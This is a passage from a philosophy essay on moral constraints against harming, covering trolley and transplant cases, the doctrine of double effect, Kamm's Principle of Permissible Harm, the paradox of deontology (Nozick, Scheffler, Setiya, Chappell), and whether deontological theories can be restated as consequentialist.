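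Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, avoids this problem by changing what the agent has to intend. In *direct agency*, the agent deliberately involves someone in something because doing so will serve his purpose, and the person comes to harm as a result. The agent doesn't have to intend the harm, or anything close to it. In *indirect agency*, the agent either intends no such involvement or intends one that doesn't contribute to the harm. The surgeon's plan requires him to do something to the young man, and what he does is fatal, so his agency is direct whether or not removing a man's heart is the same as killing him. The driver's agency is indirect because his plan doesn't require anything to happen to the man on the other track.

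Quinn thinks that direct agency isn't always wrong but needs more justification than indirect agency. His reason is Kantian. In direct agency, the agent harms the victim and also presumes that the victim is available for his purposes, and this presumption is offensive in itself.

Quinn's definition covers the cave explorers, since they mean to blast the man out of the way and the blast will kill him. But his Kantian reason for the definition fits their case less well. The explorers don't want the fat man for any purpose, and by Thomson's test they don't use him, because they could walk out if he vanished. They treat him as an obstacle, like an usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall from a balcony. Blowing him up may be just as bad as using him, but it needs a different explanation.

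### The driver who hates the man on the track

Non-consequentialists disagree about whether someone may turn a trolley away from five people if he does it because he hates the man on the other track. In Kamm's version he is the driver, and she thinks he may turn it. Thomson and Scanlon had both argued that an agent's intention can't make an otherwise permissible act wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon thinks the intention can show what was wrong with the agent's reasoning. Like Parfit with his gangster, Scanlon judges what people do separately from how they decided to do it.

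On the double effect view, the hateful driver may not turn, because he intends the death. So he ought to drive into five people whom a kinder driver would be free to save. It is hard to believe that the five should die because of how the driver feels about someone else. If he phoned a friend to ask whether he may turn, the friend would need to know how many people were on each track, but it would be strange for the friend to ask about his feelings.

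Still, intentions seem to affect whether some acts are permissible. In Kant's example, the borrower is wrong to say "I'll pay you back" because he doesn't intend to, and the same words from an honest man would be fine. Perhaps this is a special case, because a promise misleads people if the speaker doesn't intend to keep it, while a trolley has the same effect whatever the driver intends. So the objection is more convincing when applied to causing physical harm than to how we treat people in general.

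Some defenders of the means principle leave intentions out of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology includes Larry Alexander and Alec Walen among the philosophers who recognise a right against being used. In the version it describes, nobody may use a person's body, labour or talents without their consent to produce good consequences. On this view the hateful driver may turn the trolley, because the victim's body, labour and talents aren't the means by which the five survive.

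Defenders of this version must say what using a person is without mentioning what the user has in mind. Kleingeld describes a woman at a music festival who sits on a man in a drunken coma, mistaking him in the dark for a large bag. An onlooker might say that she is using him as a seat, but from her own point of view she is using a bag, and Kleingeld thinks her point of view is what matters for Kant. Similarly, a passer-by in Loop might not know that the side track curves back. The fat man's body would still save the five, so on the version without intentions the passer-by would violate his right. Alexander could coherently say that the passer-by acted impermissibly but was not to blame. Even so, the passer-by would not have shown the lack of respect that Kant and Quinn thought made using people wrong.

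### Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm

Kamm's *Principle of Permissible Harm* concerns the causal route by which the good and the harm come about. She sets aside the agent's intention and considers more than whether the rescue needs the victim. In her example, nobody can divert the trolley, but the five are sitting on a large swivel table that a bystander can turn. Turning it will carry them to a safe place, where their weight will start a rockfall that kills one man.

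Kamm thinks the bystander may turn the table. The good in this case is the safety of the five. Since there are no other dangers, their safety consists in being away from the trolley, rather than being caused by it in the way a medicine causes a recovery. The rocks fall because the five are in the safe place, so the good itself leads to the harm.

In the ordinary trolley case, the trolley's moving away from the five is likewise the same fact as their being free of it, described from the other side. That movement then takes the trolley into the one man. The principle permits an agent to save a greater number when the harm comes from the good itself, from a part of the good, or from something that stands in this close relation to it. It rules out two other kinds of route:

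- A mere causal means to the good directly harms someone. Foot's gas causes the five to recover, and its fumes kill the sixth patient.
- The harm is itself a mere causal means to the good. In Footbridge, the trolley stops because it hits the man.

The principle therefore explains both Foot's gas case and Footbridge, which the traditional doctrine of double effect could not do. It can also permit turning the trolley in Loop, because the turn frees the five from the original threat and the collision with the fat man only prevents the turn from creating a new threat.

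Kamm suggests that the causal route might matter because in the permissible cases the victim is *substituted* for the five as the person in danger. In the others he is *subordinated* to them, either because the agent uses him or because the agent treats harm to him as less important than using a helpful tool. But her treatment of the gas makes this hard to accept. She thinks the doctors could use the gas if it were harmless in itself but changed the air currents so that fatal germs drifted to the sixth patient. It would make no difference to him whether the doctors released a poisonous gas or blew fatal germs towards him, and it isn't obvious that only releasing the poisonous gas would treat him as less important than the five.

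### Where each account goes wrong

According to all these accounts, two acts can lead to the same number of deaths and still differ morally because of how the deaths are connected to the rescue. Their defenders disagree about what that connection is, and each account has trouble with a case that its defenders think they can or must explain.

Defenders of double effect admire a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. They say he intends to shield them and only foresees his own death. But his body stops the blast, so putting it there is his means. Kagan points out that if someone else shoved him onto the grenade, we would certainly say that person intended to harm him. If the soldier only foresees his death, so does the person who shoves him, and so do you when you push the fat man off the bridge. Quinn could say that a volunteer doesn't presume that anyone else is available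 for his purposes. That answer would be awkward for traditional defenders, who need to distinguish the soldier's act from suicide and don't think consent makes suicide permissible.

Aquinas's original example, killing in self-defence, is a problem for Quinn. Someone who deliberately uses lethal force to stop an attacker harms the attacker by involving him in his plan, which counts as direct agency. Quinn can reply that direct agency is only harder to justify, and that the attacker's own aggression provides the extra justification needed. But then the permission to kill in self-defence, which the doctrine was supposed to explain, depends on the attacker's aggression instead.

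The right against being used is both too broad and too narrow. Suppose everyone in a lifeboat will starve unless they kill and eat one of the group. The right forbids the killing, although the victim would have died anyway. Foot thought a similar verdict was a great objection to the absolute ban on intended killing, which would forbid the explorers to use their dynamite even if the fat man's head were inside the cave and he were about to drown with them. The right also doesn't cover killings that use nobody, so its defenders have to add other rules for these. If they judge such killings by their outcomes, the doctors are allowed to release the gas and kill the sixth patient. This will disappoint anyone who was drawn to the principle because it explained why we may not kill one person to save five.

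Kamm gives a counterexample to her own principle. The five are in the path of both a trolley and a deadly tractor. If a bystander turns the trolley, it will press a switch that stops the tractor, but it will also kill one man on the side track. His death does nothing to help the five, and turning the trolley seems as permissible as it does when there is no tractor. But the trolley's moving away is no longer the same thing as the five's being safe, because the tractor threatens them until the switch stops it. The turn only causes their safety, so the principle as she states it wrongly forbids turning the trolley. She thinks the principle needs revising to take account of the fact that the trolley, unlike Foot's gas, is one of the things threatening the five.

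## Whether one may break a constraint to prevent more breaches of it

Suppose five men are each about to murder someone, and you can stop them only by murdering a sixth person yourself. The constraint against killing forbids this, as it forbids the surgeon in Transplant to cut up the young man. *Paradox of Deontology* (Hurley, 2013) describes the general form of the case, in which injuring, lying to or killing one person would prevent two other people from doing the same to two other victims. Most people think it would still be wrong to do so.

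This verdict is harder to defend than the one on Transplant. The surgeon's patients will die of organ failure if he refuses, so a defender of the constraint can say that murder is much worse than natural death. That doesn't help here, because refusing leads to five murders. Likewise, counting each killing as especially bad could not protect the innocent man in Judge and Rioters, because the mob would kill the hostages. If we forbid murder because it is terrible, a constraint that requires us to allow more murders seems to defeat its own purpose. Philosophers call this problem the *paradox of deontology*.

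### Rights as goals and rights as limits

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagined a theory that takes rights seriously but treats respect for them as a goal. He called it a "utilitarianism of rights". Write R(a) for the total of rights violations that anyone will commit if you do a, with worse violations counting for more. The theory then says:

**Do whichever available act a makes R(a) smallest.**

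If you murder the sixth person, R is 1, and if you refuse, R is 5, so the theory implies that you should murder him. In Nozick's own example, a mob is killing and burning its way through part of a town. Someone could punish a man he knows to be innocent to calm the mob, and claim to be protecting people's rights. A theory that aims to minimize rights violations instead of maximizing happiness therefore still doesn't protect the judge's victim.

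Nozick thought we should treat rights as *side constraints*, which limit what we may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of having fewer violations:

**Choose only among the acts by which you yourself violate nobody's rights.**

Nozick asked how a concern that people not violate a constraint could lead someone to refuse to violate it even when violating it would prevent more violations. He answered that people are separate. A person may sensibly put up with pain at the dentist's because he will benefit later. But society isn't a person who can make that kind of trade, and someone we sacrifice for others gets nothing in return.

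That is true, but the five victims are separate people too, and each of them will lose his only life and get nothing in return. Although the separateness of persons explains why saving the five doesn't compensate the man you kill, it doesn't explain why you should let five people suffer an uncompensated loss when you could have limited that loss to one person.

### Scheffler's charge

Scheffler turned Nozick's question into an argument that constraints look irrational. A defender might explain the constraint against murder by citing something objectionable about murder, such as that it destroys a life or violates a right. Whatever the feature is, five murders have it five times over. Anyone who objects to it should apparently want to minimize it, and so should commit one murder to prevent five.

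Scheffler thought this argument gets its force from an idea he called *maximizing rationality*. If you accept a goal, and one of your two options is certain to achieve it better than the other, it is rational, other things being equal, to choose that option. He did not claim that this is all there is to rationality, but he thought defenders of constraints still had to explain why a person should depart from maximizing rationality.

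Promises show that the form of a constraint is not irrational. If I have promised to meet you at noon, I shouldn't miss our meeting to get two strangers to keep theirs. My promise gave you a claim to my turning up, and other people's punctuality doesn't satisfy it. The constraint against killing is harder to explain this way, because I never promised the sixth person anything. My reason not to kill him seems to come from the value of his life, and each of the other five lives has the same value.

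Bruns (2021), in *The Paradox of Deontology*, argues that there are two puzzles here and that earlier answers dealt with only one. He gives the example of someone who could murder a rich uncle and give the inheritance to charity. This seems wrong even if someone else will otherwise murder two uncles, each half as rich, for the same purpose. The *rationality paradox* is how it can be rational to think the murder wrong when it would prevent more murders that are wrong for the same reason. Answering it requires basing the constraint on some value that nobody can promote by reducing the number of murders. But that leads to the *value paradox*, which is how it can be decent to care about this other value while more people are being murdered.

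### Answering for one's own acts

Nagel answers the rationality paradox by arguing that each person has a special responsibility for their own actions. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he describes a driver whose passengers are badly hurt in a crash on a deserted road. The driver reaches a house where an old woman is looking after her grandchild. She has a car, but he frightens her so much that she locks herself in the bathroom. He could probably make her tell him where the keys are by twisting the child's arm.

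Judged from the outside, the child's pain is a small evil compared with what may happen to the passengers. Nagel thinks it looks different to the driver, because he would have to aim at the pain and twist the child's arm harder if the child didn't cry. Evil should repel us, and he would be letting it guide him. If this is right, each person's aim is to do no evil himself. Refusing to do evil is then not irrational, even if the murderers go on to kill their victims, because you achieve your own aim by refusing.

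The value paradox applies directly to this answer. Bruns compares the answer to telling people to put their own moral house in order before attending to anything else. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, reports the similar complaint that a person who reasons this way objects only to dirtying her own hands. Dougherty finds it hard to believe that this could justify letting more people die.

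Someone who refuses to kill one person to prevent five other killings may be thinking only about that person, not about keeping his own hands clean. And there is a good reason to doubt that constraints are about keeping one's record clean. Suppose you planted a bomb that will kill five people, you now regret it, and you can stop it only by throwing a bystander on top of it. Throwing the bystander would leave you guilty of one murder instead of five, so someone who cared mainly about his record would do it. Kamm, who discusses a case of this kind, thinks that you may not, and Thomson said the same about a surgeon who had poisoned his own patients.

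This makes the refusal look less self-absorbed, but it is a problem for Nagel's explanation. If I have a special responsibility for my own murders, it should cover the five I am about to complete as well as the one I am contemplating. Dougherty notes that a constraint which forbids killing to prevent one's own killings at other times must be relative to times as well as agents. It has to forbid me to kill now, and a special concern with my own acts doesn't explain why the time matters.

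Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, defends an agent-based answer that depends on the relation between you and your would-be victims. The answer is less self-centred because the reason to refuse concerns the sixth person as well as you. It also explains why murders by other people don't count in the same way, since their victims don't stand in that relation to you. In the bomb case all six people would be your victims, so a relational account needs a further reason for sparing the sixth.

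### The status of being inviolable

Kamm seeks to explain the constraint by the status of the person who would be killed. Suppose morality allowed you to murder one person to prevent five murders. Then others could permissibly kill anyone, including the five you rescued, whenever this reduced the number of murders. If morality forbids the murder, everyone is to that extent *inviolable*. The five victims keep this status even when they are murdered, because their murderers act wrongly.

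The appeal to inviolability is a good answer to the rationality paradox. Inviolability depends on what morality permits, not on how many murders happen, so you can't give people more of it by committing a murder. If morality permitted murder to minimize murders, everyone would lose their inviolability.

One objection is that the argument resembles wishful thinking. It may be better to be inviolable, but that doesn't show that we are. Nagel later defended rights in a similar way and admitted that it was a curious type of argument. A defender might say that the argument only describes what people must be like if the constraint exists. Then the argument removes the appearance of contradiction but gives no independent reason to believe in the constraint.

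Another objection is that people have an interest in being saved as well as in not being killed. If you may kill one person to prevent five murders, everyone is more violable but also has a stronger claim to rescue. Critics call this rival status *saveability*. A being whom nobody may sacrifice does not obviously matter more than one whom others must do whatever it takes to save. As in Harsanyi's argument, people who didn't know which of the six in the minimizing case they would be might reasonably prefer to be saveable, since they would be much more likely to survive.

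A defender can reply that the two kinds of status differ, because inviolability protects my own body and life, while a right to have you kill someone for my sake is a claim on somebody else's. This seems to me the best reply available, but it assumes that a person's claim over his own life is stronger than other people's claims to be rescued, which is close to what the argument was meant to establish. Bruns tries to strengthen Kamm's account with *hyperinviolability*, on which our moral standing has priority over the significance of what might happen to us, but the five people about to be murdered might still ask why it should have that priority.

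### Whether wrongs add up

Scheffler's argument assumes that five murders are worse than one. John Taurek questioned this kind of assumption in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He argued that each of the five victims loses one life, just as the sixth person would, and nobody suffers all five deaths. If we deny that such losses add up, then murdering one person to prevent five murders doesn't reduce any total loss, and the paradox disappears.

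This reasoning has implications that are very hard to accept. If a doctor can give a scarce drug to one patient or to five, it implies that the larger number is no reason to choose the five. Taurek accepted this and said that he would toss a coin. The tram driver would also have no reason to steer towards one man instead of five. Most non-consequentialists want to say that both the doctor and the driver have reason to save the five, and Foot's argument about the driver depends on how many people would be killed.

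A more moderate view is that numbers matter when you choose whom to rescue, but don't justify wronging one person to prevent more wrongs. The five have claims against you only for help, and the sixth person's claim that you not kill him is stricter, as Foot argued. This view avoids Taurek's conclusion that numbers don't count even in rescues, but only by relying on the difference between killing and failing to save.

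### What a bystander should want

Although you must not murder the sixth person, a bystander could still hope that you do, since fewer people would die. Kieran Setiya disagrees in *Must Consequentialists Kill?* (2018). He holds that, in general, when you should not harm one person to benefit others, you should not want anyone else to do so either.

The surgeon case makes this plausible. Suppose a nurse sees the surgeon about to put the young man under anaesthetic and could stop him by locking the operating theatre. Most people would think well of her if she did, even though the five patients would then die. It would be odd for her to think he was doing something terrible and still hope he succeeded.

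Dougherty had already written constraints in this form. In his example, the mafia will kill two strangers unless you kill a third. The usual rule requires each person to make sure that *she* doesn't kill to stop other people from killing, while his alternative requires each person to make sure that *nobody* does. His rule is agent-neutral because it gives everybody the same aim. It also meets the complaint about dirty hands, because a bystander whose hands will be clean either way has the same reason to object to the killing as the person who would do it.

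Setiya concludes that a consequentialist doesn't have to commit one murder to prevent five. As Chappell (2017) reports in *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction*, Setiya defines consequentialism as the view that you should do one of the acts whose consequences you should prefer to the rest. On this definition, the consequences you should prefer don't depend on who you are. If everybody should prefer the five murders to the one that would prevent them, a theory of this kind can forbid the one. Chappell thinks the definition should be resisted, but the claim about what bystanders should prefer doesn't depend on it.

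A case in Chappell's (2017) *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* shows why the preference is hard to explain. Five people are each about to kill someone in order to prevent five ordinary murders, and you can stop all five only by killing one person yourself. If each of their killings is worse than five ordinary murders, the five together are worse than 25. Your killing must be worse than all five together, or you ought to commit it. The badness of a killing would then grow with the amount of wrongdoing it prevents, which is hard to believe. Portmore's *Consequentializing Constraints* describes a way to avoid adding up the badness of the killings, in which everyone gives minimizing these preventive breaches priority over minimizing breaches in general. But you would commit one preventive killing and stop five, so that ranking of aims seems to require you to kill.

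Setiya explains the preference by the order of events. At the start, five people will be killed unless someone saves them by killing a stranger. He holds that this is already as bad as if they were simply going to be killed. "Ethically speaking, the damage has been done," he writes, and killing the stranger makes things worse. One reader pointed out to Chappell that the badness then doesn't multiply, since each new killing adds only one to the total. In the example, the 25 ordinary murders and the five preventive killings make 30, and yours makes 31. Chappell found this a plausible reading of Setiya, but replied that saving five lives surely does some good, so a killing that makes things worse overall must be bad enough to outweigh that good.

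The damage has also not literally been done while the five people are still alive. If a policeman arrests the murderers before they fire, everyone agrees that things have turned out much better. Chappell (2020), in *A New Paradox of Deontology*, adds that if lightning killed one person and thereby prevented five murders, we should surely prefer that to the five murders. So Setiya must hold that saving the five is a great improvement when an arrest or lightning saves them, but hardly an improvement when a wrongful killing does.

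### Cox and Hammerton's reply

In *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints*, Cox and Hammerton (2021) argue that Setiya's account fails to capture some features of constraints. They find it highly plausible that what an agent must do is linked to what others should want her to do, but they dispute which explains the other. In one case, they argue that the agent-neutral reason derives from an agent-relative one.

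If a father ought to sit with his sick daughter, a decent neighbour will hope that he does. The neighbour's hope is agent-neutral in the sense that anyone might share it, but it makes sense only because the man is her father. It would be a mistake to conclude that his duty to her comes from a general preference that fathers sit with their daughters. Similarly, the nurse may want the surgeon to stop because *he* must not kill the young man. Her preference would then be evidence that he is under a constraint, but the constraint would not consist in her preference.

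Hammerton had earlier criticised Dougherty's rule, and named the act it concerns *preventive killing*. Portmore also objects to Dougherty and Setiya, arguing that we prefer someone else to be the violator. If either you or a stranger is going to commit the same murder, you may reasonably hope it will be the stranger. A purely agent-neutral constraint gives you no reason to care which of you does it. This doesn't refute Setiya's claim about bystanders, though, because a person could have a general reason to want nobody to commit such a murder and a further reason not to be the one who does. Chappell (2021), in *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral*, thinks this mixed view is the most plausible one for a defender of agent-neutral constraints.

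### Chappell's four outcomes

Chappell is a consequentialist, and he accepts Setiya's claim about bystanders in order to argue against constraints. Chappell (2022), in *Preference and Prevention*, concludes that people who believe in constraints cannot care enough about whether an attempt to prevent murders succeeds. He lays out the steps in *The Cost of Constraints* (2021). Five other people are about to commit a murder each, and an agent he calls Protagonist may be able to stop them by killing a sixth victim. There are four possible outcomes:

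| Outcome | What Protagonist does | Murders |
|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | nothing, so the others go ahead | 5 |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | kills one person and stops the others | 1 |
| Failed Prevention | kills one person to stop the others, but they go ahead | 6 |
| Six Killings | kills one person for fun, and the others go ahead | 6 |

He then ranks them from the point of view of a bystander:

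1. Five Killings is preferable to One Killing to Prevent Five. Anyone who accepts the constraint and Setiya's claim about bystanders must say this.
2. One Killing to Prevent Five is *vastly* preferable to Failed Prevention, which contains the same wrongful killing and five more murders. By "vastly" he means by more than the difference that one ordinary murder makes.
3. Failed Prevention is at least as good as Six Killings. The same people die, and trying to save lives is no worse a motive than enjoying murder.
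4. Five Killings is not vastly preferable to Six Killings, because the difference between them is one ordinary murder.

These claims can't all be true. Write B for how strongly a bystander should want an outcome not to happen, and m for the difference that one ordinary murder makes. Then B(Six Killings) − B(Five Killings) = m. The first claim puts One Killing to Prevent Five above Five Killings in badness, and the third puts Failed Prevention no higher than Six Killings. Both therefore lie within a range of width m, and it follows that:

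**B(Failed Prevention) − B(One Killing to Prevent Five) < m**

With m = 10, for instance, Five Killings scores 50 and Six Killings 60. One Killing to Prevent Five must score more than 50 and Failed Prevention at most 60. The murder of five more people then adds less than 10 to the score, though it should add about 50. This implies that once Protagonist has killed his victim, it hardly matters whether the other five live. Chappell thinks that this is disrespectful to them and conflicts with the seriousness about killing that leads people to accept constraints.

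A defender could reply that killing someone as a means is far worse than ordinary murder. If it scores 100 for badness and an ordinary murder scores 10, then One Killing to Prevent Five scores 100 and Failed Prevention scores 150, which leaves the proper gap of 50 between them. But Six Killings still scores 60, so a bystander should prefer that Protagonist kill his victim for fun rather than in a failed attempt to save five people, which almost nobody will accept.

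The defender's other option is to deny that these preferences lie on a single scale. The four outcomes can be put in a consistent order, with Five Killings best, One Killing to Prevent Five next, and the two outcomes with six murders at the bottom. The contradiction appears only if we assume that the sizes of the gaps add up. The defender could say that the wrongness of the killing settles whether we should want it to happen, and that once it has happened, the only remaining question is how many people survive, which matters enormously. This view is coherent, and it suits people who already think that constraints aren't weights to be added to others. But "modest" and "enormous" seem to measure the same thing, so the defender has to explain how one outcome can be enormously better than another when the whole distance from the best outcome to the worst is modest.

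### Quiet and robust deontology

Chappell's argument doesn't work against Nagel's kind of view, on which each agent answers for his own acts. If an agent assigns a badness of 10 to a murder by someone else and 100 to a murder of her own, then for her Five Killings totals 50, One Killing to Prevent Five totals 100, and both outcomes with six murders total 150. She therefore prefers not to kill, but if she does kill, saving the five still makes the outcome better by 50. A bystander can't reason this way, because none of the murders is his own.

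Most defenders of constraints apparently accept what Chappell, in *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, calls "quiet" deontology, on which I must not kill the sixth person but have no reason to want other people to refuse. "Robust" deontology says that everyone should want the constraint respected. By his account, nearly every deontologist who commented on his paper, including all the critical referees at several journals, ended up endorsing the quiet view. He names Jake Zuehl and Andrew Moon as exceptions. One journal rejected the paper as uninteresting on the grounds that nobody held the robust view.

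Chappell finds the quiet view very strange. In *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* he imagines a quiet deontologist near the footbridge who shouts "Push!" to a man on it. The man tells him to do it himself, and the deontologist answers that this would be wrong. He admits that it would be just as wrong for the man to push, but says that is not his concern. In a later version, a robot will push the fat man if a majority of the onlookers vote for it. Chappell argues that quiet deontologists should abstain and let the lone utilitarian decide the vote, since they want the robot to push. He adds that they should stop arguing against policies such as a market in kidneys, if they think the policies would do more good and object only that adopting them would be wrong.

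Some of this strangeness goes away on inspection. A reader of Chappell's posts suggested that a quiet deontologist would be appalled at the five murderers, not at the person who rightly refused to kill. People also often regret their duties. A bodyguard who must protect his client from a minor injury may wish he were free to save a stranger's life. Chappell objects that the bodyguard has a special obligation to one person, while the constraint against killing applies to everyone. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that regretting a constraint makes no sense.

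The advice to stand aside doesn't follow either. Another reader proposed that there may be a constraint against letting someone die as a means, as well as against killing someone as a means. The onlooker would then have to vote against the robot, and the nurse would have to lock the operating theatre, whatever they hoped would happen. Chappell accepts that the quiet deontologist could say this, but finds the resulting attitude peculiar, because the deontologist would save the fat man and think it bad luck to have been close enough to be obliged to.

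The published argument has moved from whether constraints are irrational to what their defenders should hope for. Some writers, such as Steuwer, still look for an agent-based justification, and Hammerton (2025), in *Constraints without tears for consequentialists*, defends a version of consequentialism in which each agent ranks outcomes differently. The quiet view is consistent, but its critics object that its attitudes are unattractive. I expect many people who condemn the surgeon to find those attitudes unattractive too, because they think he should refuse to operate and also hope that he does. For them, Chappell's four outcomes remain a serious problem.

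## Whether every moral theory can be restated as consequentialist

Hammerton's consequentialism, on which each agent ranks outcomes differently, forbids the surgeon to cut up the young man, as do most of consequentialism's opponents. If a consequentialist can reach the same verdicts as her opponents, it's no longer obvious what they disagree about. Some philosophers think consequentialists can match the verdicts of every plausible moral theory, and they call this procedure *consequentializing*.

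### How to restate a theory

Consequentializing a theory means taking its verdicts as given and ranking outcomes so that the right act always has the best one. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes the philosopher James Dreier's method, which is to take whatever features of an act are relevant under the theory and "build them into the consequences". This is possible because an outcome includes the act itself. If a theory forbids breaking promises, the new version counts a broken promise as a bad part of an outcome. If the theory allows no exceptions, the new version ranks every outcome with a broken promise below every outcome without one.

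A theory can also be restated mechanically, by ranking the outcome of every act it permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. Act consequentialism then gives the same verdicts as the original theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this method to the view that acts are right if they accord with God's will, and that God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. In the restated version, an outcome in which the agent keeps the commandments ranks above one in which the agent breaks them. Lying is still wrong, but because of how its outcome ranks rather than because God forbids it.

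Portmore (2007) argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that any plausible moral theory can be restated as consequentialist. Advocates of such restatement usually want to keep Foot's "rather simple thought", that it can't be right to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one, without approving of the surgeon. Dreier wanted to remove what he called a "stigma" from common-sense morality, whose defenders have to say that we must sometimes do less good than we could, which sounds paradoxical.

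Counting killings as especially bad is not enough, because the mob's killings are just as bad as the judge's. In 1982, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen supplied the missing step with the idea of *evaluator-relative* value, which means that how good an outcome is can depend on who is evaluating it.

### Three people who can each kill

In *A Fault Line in Ethical Theory*, Nair describes Mary, who can murder one innocent person to prevent Sally and Tim from murdering one person each. Suppose Sally and Tim could each face the same choice. On a ranking that everyone shares and that counts killings equally, the outcome with fewer killings is better. An agent-relative ranking places every outcome in which the agent kills below every outcome in which the agent doesn't.

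| Who chooses | If that person kills | If that person refuses | Better on the shared ranking | Better on that person's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | Mary kills | Sally and Tim kill | killing | refusing |
| Sally | Sally kills | Mary and Tim kill | killing | refusing |
| Tim | Tim kills | Mary and Sally kill | killing | refusing |

So the shared ranking requires each of them to kill, while the relative rankings forbid it. A bystander should still hope that Mary kills, which is the quiet deontology Chappell criticized.

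On Sen's view, an agent need not rank a killing she commits as the worst outcome whatever the stakes. If a murder I commit counts as 50 and any other death as 1, I may murder only to prevent fifty or more deaths. This weighting also avoids Nagel's objection about the broken arm, since a murder by someone else gets no extra weight. Sen's idea can therefore reproduce threshold deontology as well as absolutism.

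The shared ranking requires the killings only because it counts them equally. Nair points out that a consequentialist could instead give extra value to refusing with "clean hands", meaning that one would refuse whatever was at stake. The consequentialist could then rank all three refusals best without contradiction. Setiya's agent-neutral constraint has the same effect, because he thinks everyone should prefer the two murders to the one that would prevent them.

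### One's own earlier killings

Relativity to the agent is still not enough when the murders you could prevent are your own, as in the case of the planted bomb. If each murder you commit has a badness of 10, leaving the bomb alone has a badness of 50 and throwing the bystander onto it has a badness of 10, so by this scoring you should throw him.

Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, points out that the consequentializer would then have to make the ranking relative to the time as well. For an agent *i* choosing at time *t*, the badness of an outcome could be:

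**10 × (killings that i commits at t) + (all other killings)**

Throwing the bystander now scores 10 and leaving the bomb alone scores 5, so you should leave it alone. But your ranking will then change from day to day. Suppose you will kill two people in a rage tomorrow unless you kill someone today. On today's ranking, killing scores 10 and refusing scores 2, so you should refuse. On tomorrow's ranking, killing scores 1 and refusing scores 20, so tomorrow you should wish that you had killed. This is odd, but no odder than the bystander's hope that Mary will kill, since in both cases someone is evaluating a killing from a position other than the killer's at the time.

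### Good from whose point of view?

Sen compared moral evaluation to looking at Mount Everest. The mountain can be beautiful from five miles to the south and not from five miles to the east, and both judgments can be objective. Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, accepts this about Everest but doubts that it applies to moral evaluation. The two viewers judge the mountain differently because different patterns of light reach them. But if Jones's son breaks his leg, Jones and his neighbour Smith are judging the same broken leg. Perhaps Jones ought to care more about it than Smith does, but Regan thinks that is different from the injury being worse from Jones's point of view.

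Regan also asks why Jones should act on his own evaluation when he knows that his act has good consequences from his point of view and bad ones from Smith's, and both evaluations are equally correct. Jones can answer that each person is required to maximize the good from his own position. But that is a further principle about right action, and his judgments of goodness don't explain it. Regan concedes that goodness still helps explain rightness on a relative theory, but less than it does when everyone shares one ranking.

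The phrase "good relative to me" is obscure. *Commonsense Consequentialism*, a review of Portmore's 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that minimizing my own murders may be neither better overall nor better for me, since someone might torture me as a result. Portmore therefore ranks outcomes by what the agent has most reason to prefer. This is easier to understand. Dreier observes that I may fittingly prefer my children's safety to that of yours, while you fittingly prefer the reverse. It also partly answers Regan, because nobody finds it mysterious that I should act on the preferences I ought to have. But the consequentializer must now explain why Mary ought to prefer two murders by other people to one of her own. If the only reason is that it would be wrong for her to murder, the preference can't explain why it would be wrong.

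### Brown's three conditions

Whether every theory can pass as consequentialist depends on how much the word "consequentialist" demands. Brown starts from the slogan that we ought to maximize the good, and tries to make the consequentializer's task as easy as possible. He ignores explanation and asks only whether a theory's verdicts fit exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, with the right acts always being those whose outcomes come top. Write R(i, A) for the outcomes that person *i* may choose when the available outcomes are A. Brown proves that a theory meets his definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

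- *Agent neutrality:* R(i, A) = R(j, A). If two people faced the same options, the same ones would be right for both.
- *No moral dilemmas:* R(i, A) is never empty, so there is always something right to do.
- *Dominance:* if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, y is never right when x is available.

Constraints, such as the one against killing, are not agent-neutral. In one possible world Mary kills someone and Sally kills nobody, and in another Sally kills someone and Mary kills nobody. Given a choice between these worlds, Mary must choose the second and Sally the first. A ranking shared by both women cannot put each world above the other, and ranking the worlds equally would permit each woman to choose the one in which she kills.

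Some absolutists think that sometimes every available option is wrong. In Anscombe's example, a man who must either lie or betray a fugitive sins whichever he does, unless he finds another way out. A consequentialist ranking of his two options cannot make both wrong, because the best available option counts as right.

Dominance rules out theories that require only doing fairly well. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent of the well-being that the best alternative would. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120 units, the standard is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If the third option produced 60 instead of 120, the standard would drop to 80, and both would be right. A fixed ranking can't make the option worth 80 wrong in the first case and right in the second when the option worth 100 is right in both.

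One reply is that Brown should allow rankings relative to each person. Two runners in a race both aim to win, though different results would satisfy them, and perhaps everyone likewise has the single aim of respecting rights *oneself*. Brown tries this by ranking pairs, each made up of a world and a person. But someone making a choice compares outcomes only from their own position, never an outcome as it is for Mary with an outcome as it is for Sally. Many different rankings of the pairs therefore give the same verdicts, so no single one can be "the good" that everybody ought to maximize.

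This result is weaker than it sounds, because Portmore needs only a ranking for each agent, and it doesn't matter to him that nothing settles how Mary's ranking compares with Sally's. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* goes further, arguing against Brown that even agent-neutral consequentialism can include constraints if it evaluates states of affairs in the first person. Brown's proof does show that a consequentialist who insists on one good for everybody is making a substantial claim. He counts this in consequentialism's favour, since a theory that fitted every possible verdict would be empty. He also suggests that non-consequentialists can escape Dreier's stigma by denying that the good exists, which is close to Foot's "blank".

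### Do constraints mark a real divide?

Oddie and Milne (1991), in *Act and value*, seem to prove the opposite of Brown's result. According to Nair, they prove that, given finitely many agents, times and available acts, any set of verdicts about what people may and must do fits some assignment of value to outcomes. On that assignment, which is the same for everyone, the right acts have the greatest expected value. They answer examples like Mary and Sally's two worlds by denying that anybody in them can genuinely act, which Nair finds implausible.

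Nair's main reply is that the theorem assumes so little about value that the resulting ranking may have nothing to do with goodness. If we turn the ranking upside down, the theorem equally supports the absurd theory that we should always do what has the *worse* expected value. That theory recommends punching John in the face for no reason, and punching him counts as "better" on the inverted ranking only in a sense of "better" that means worse.

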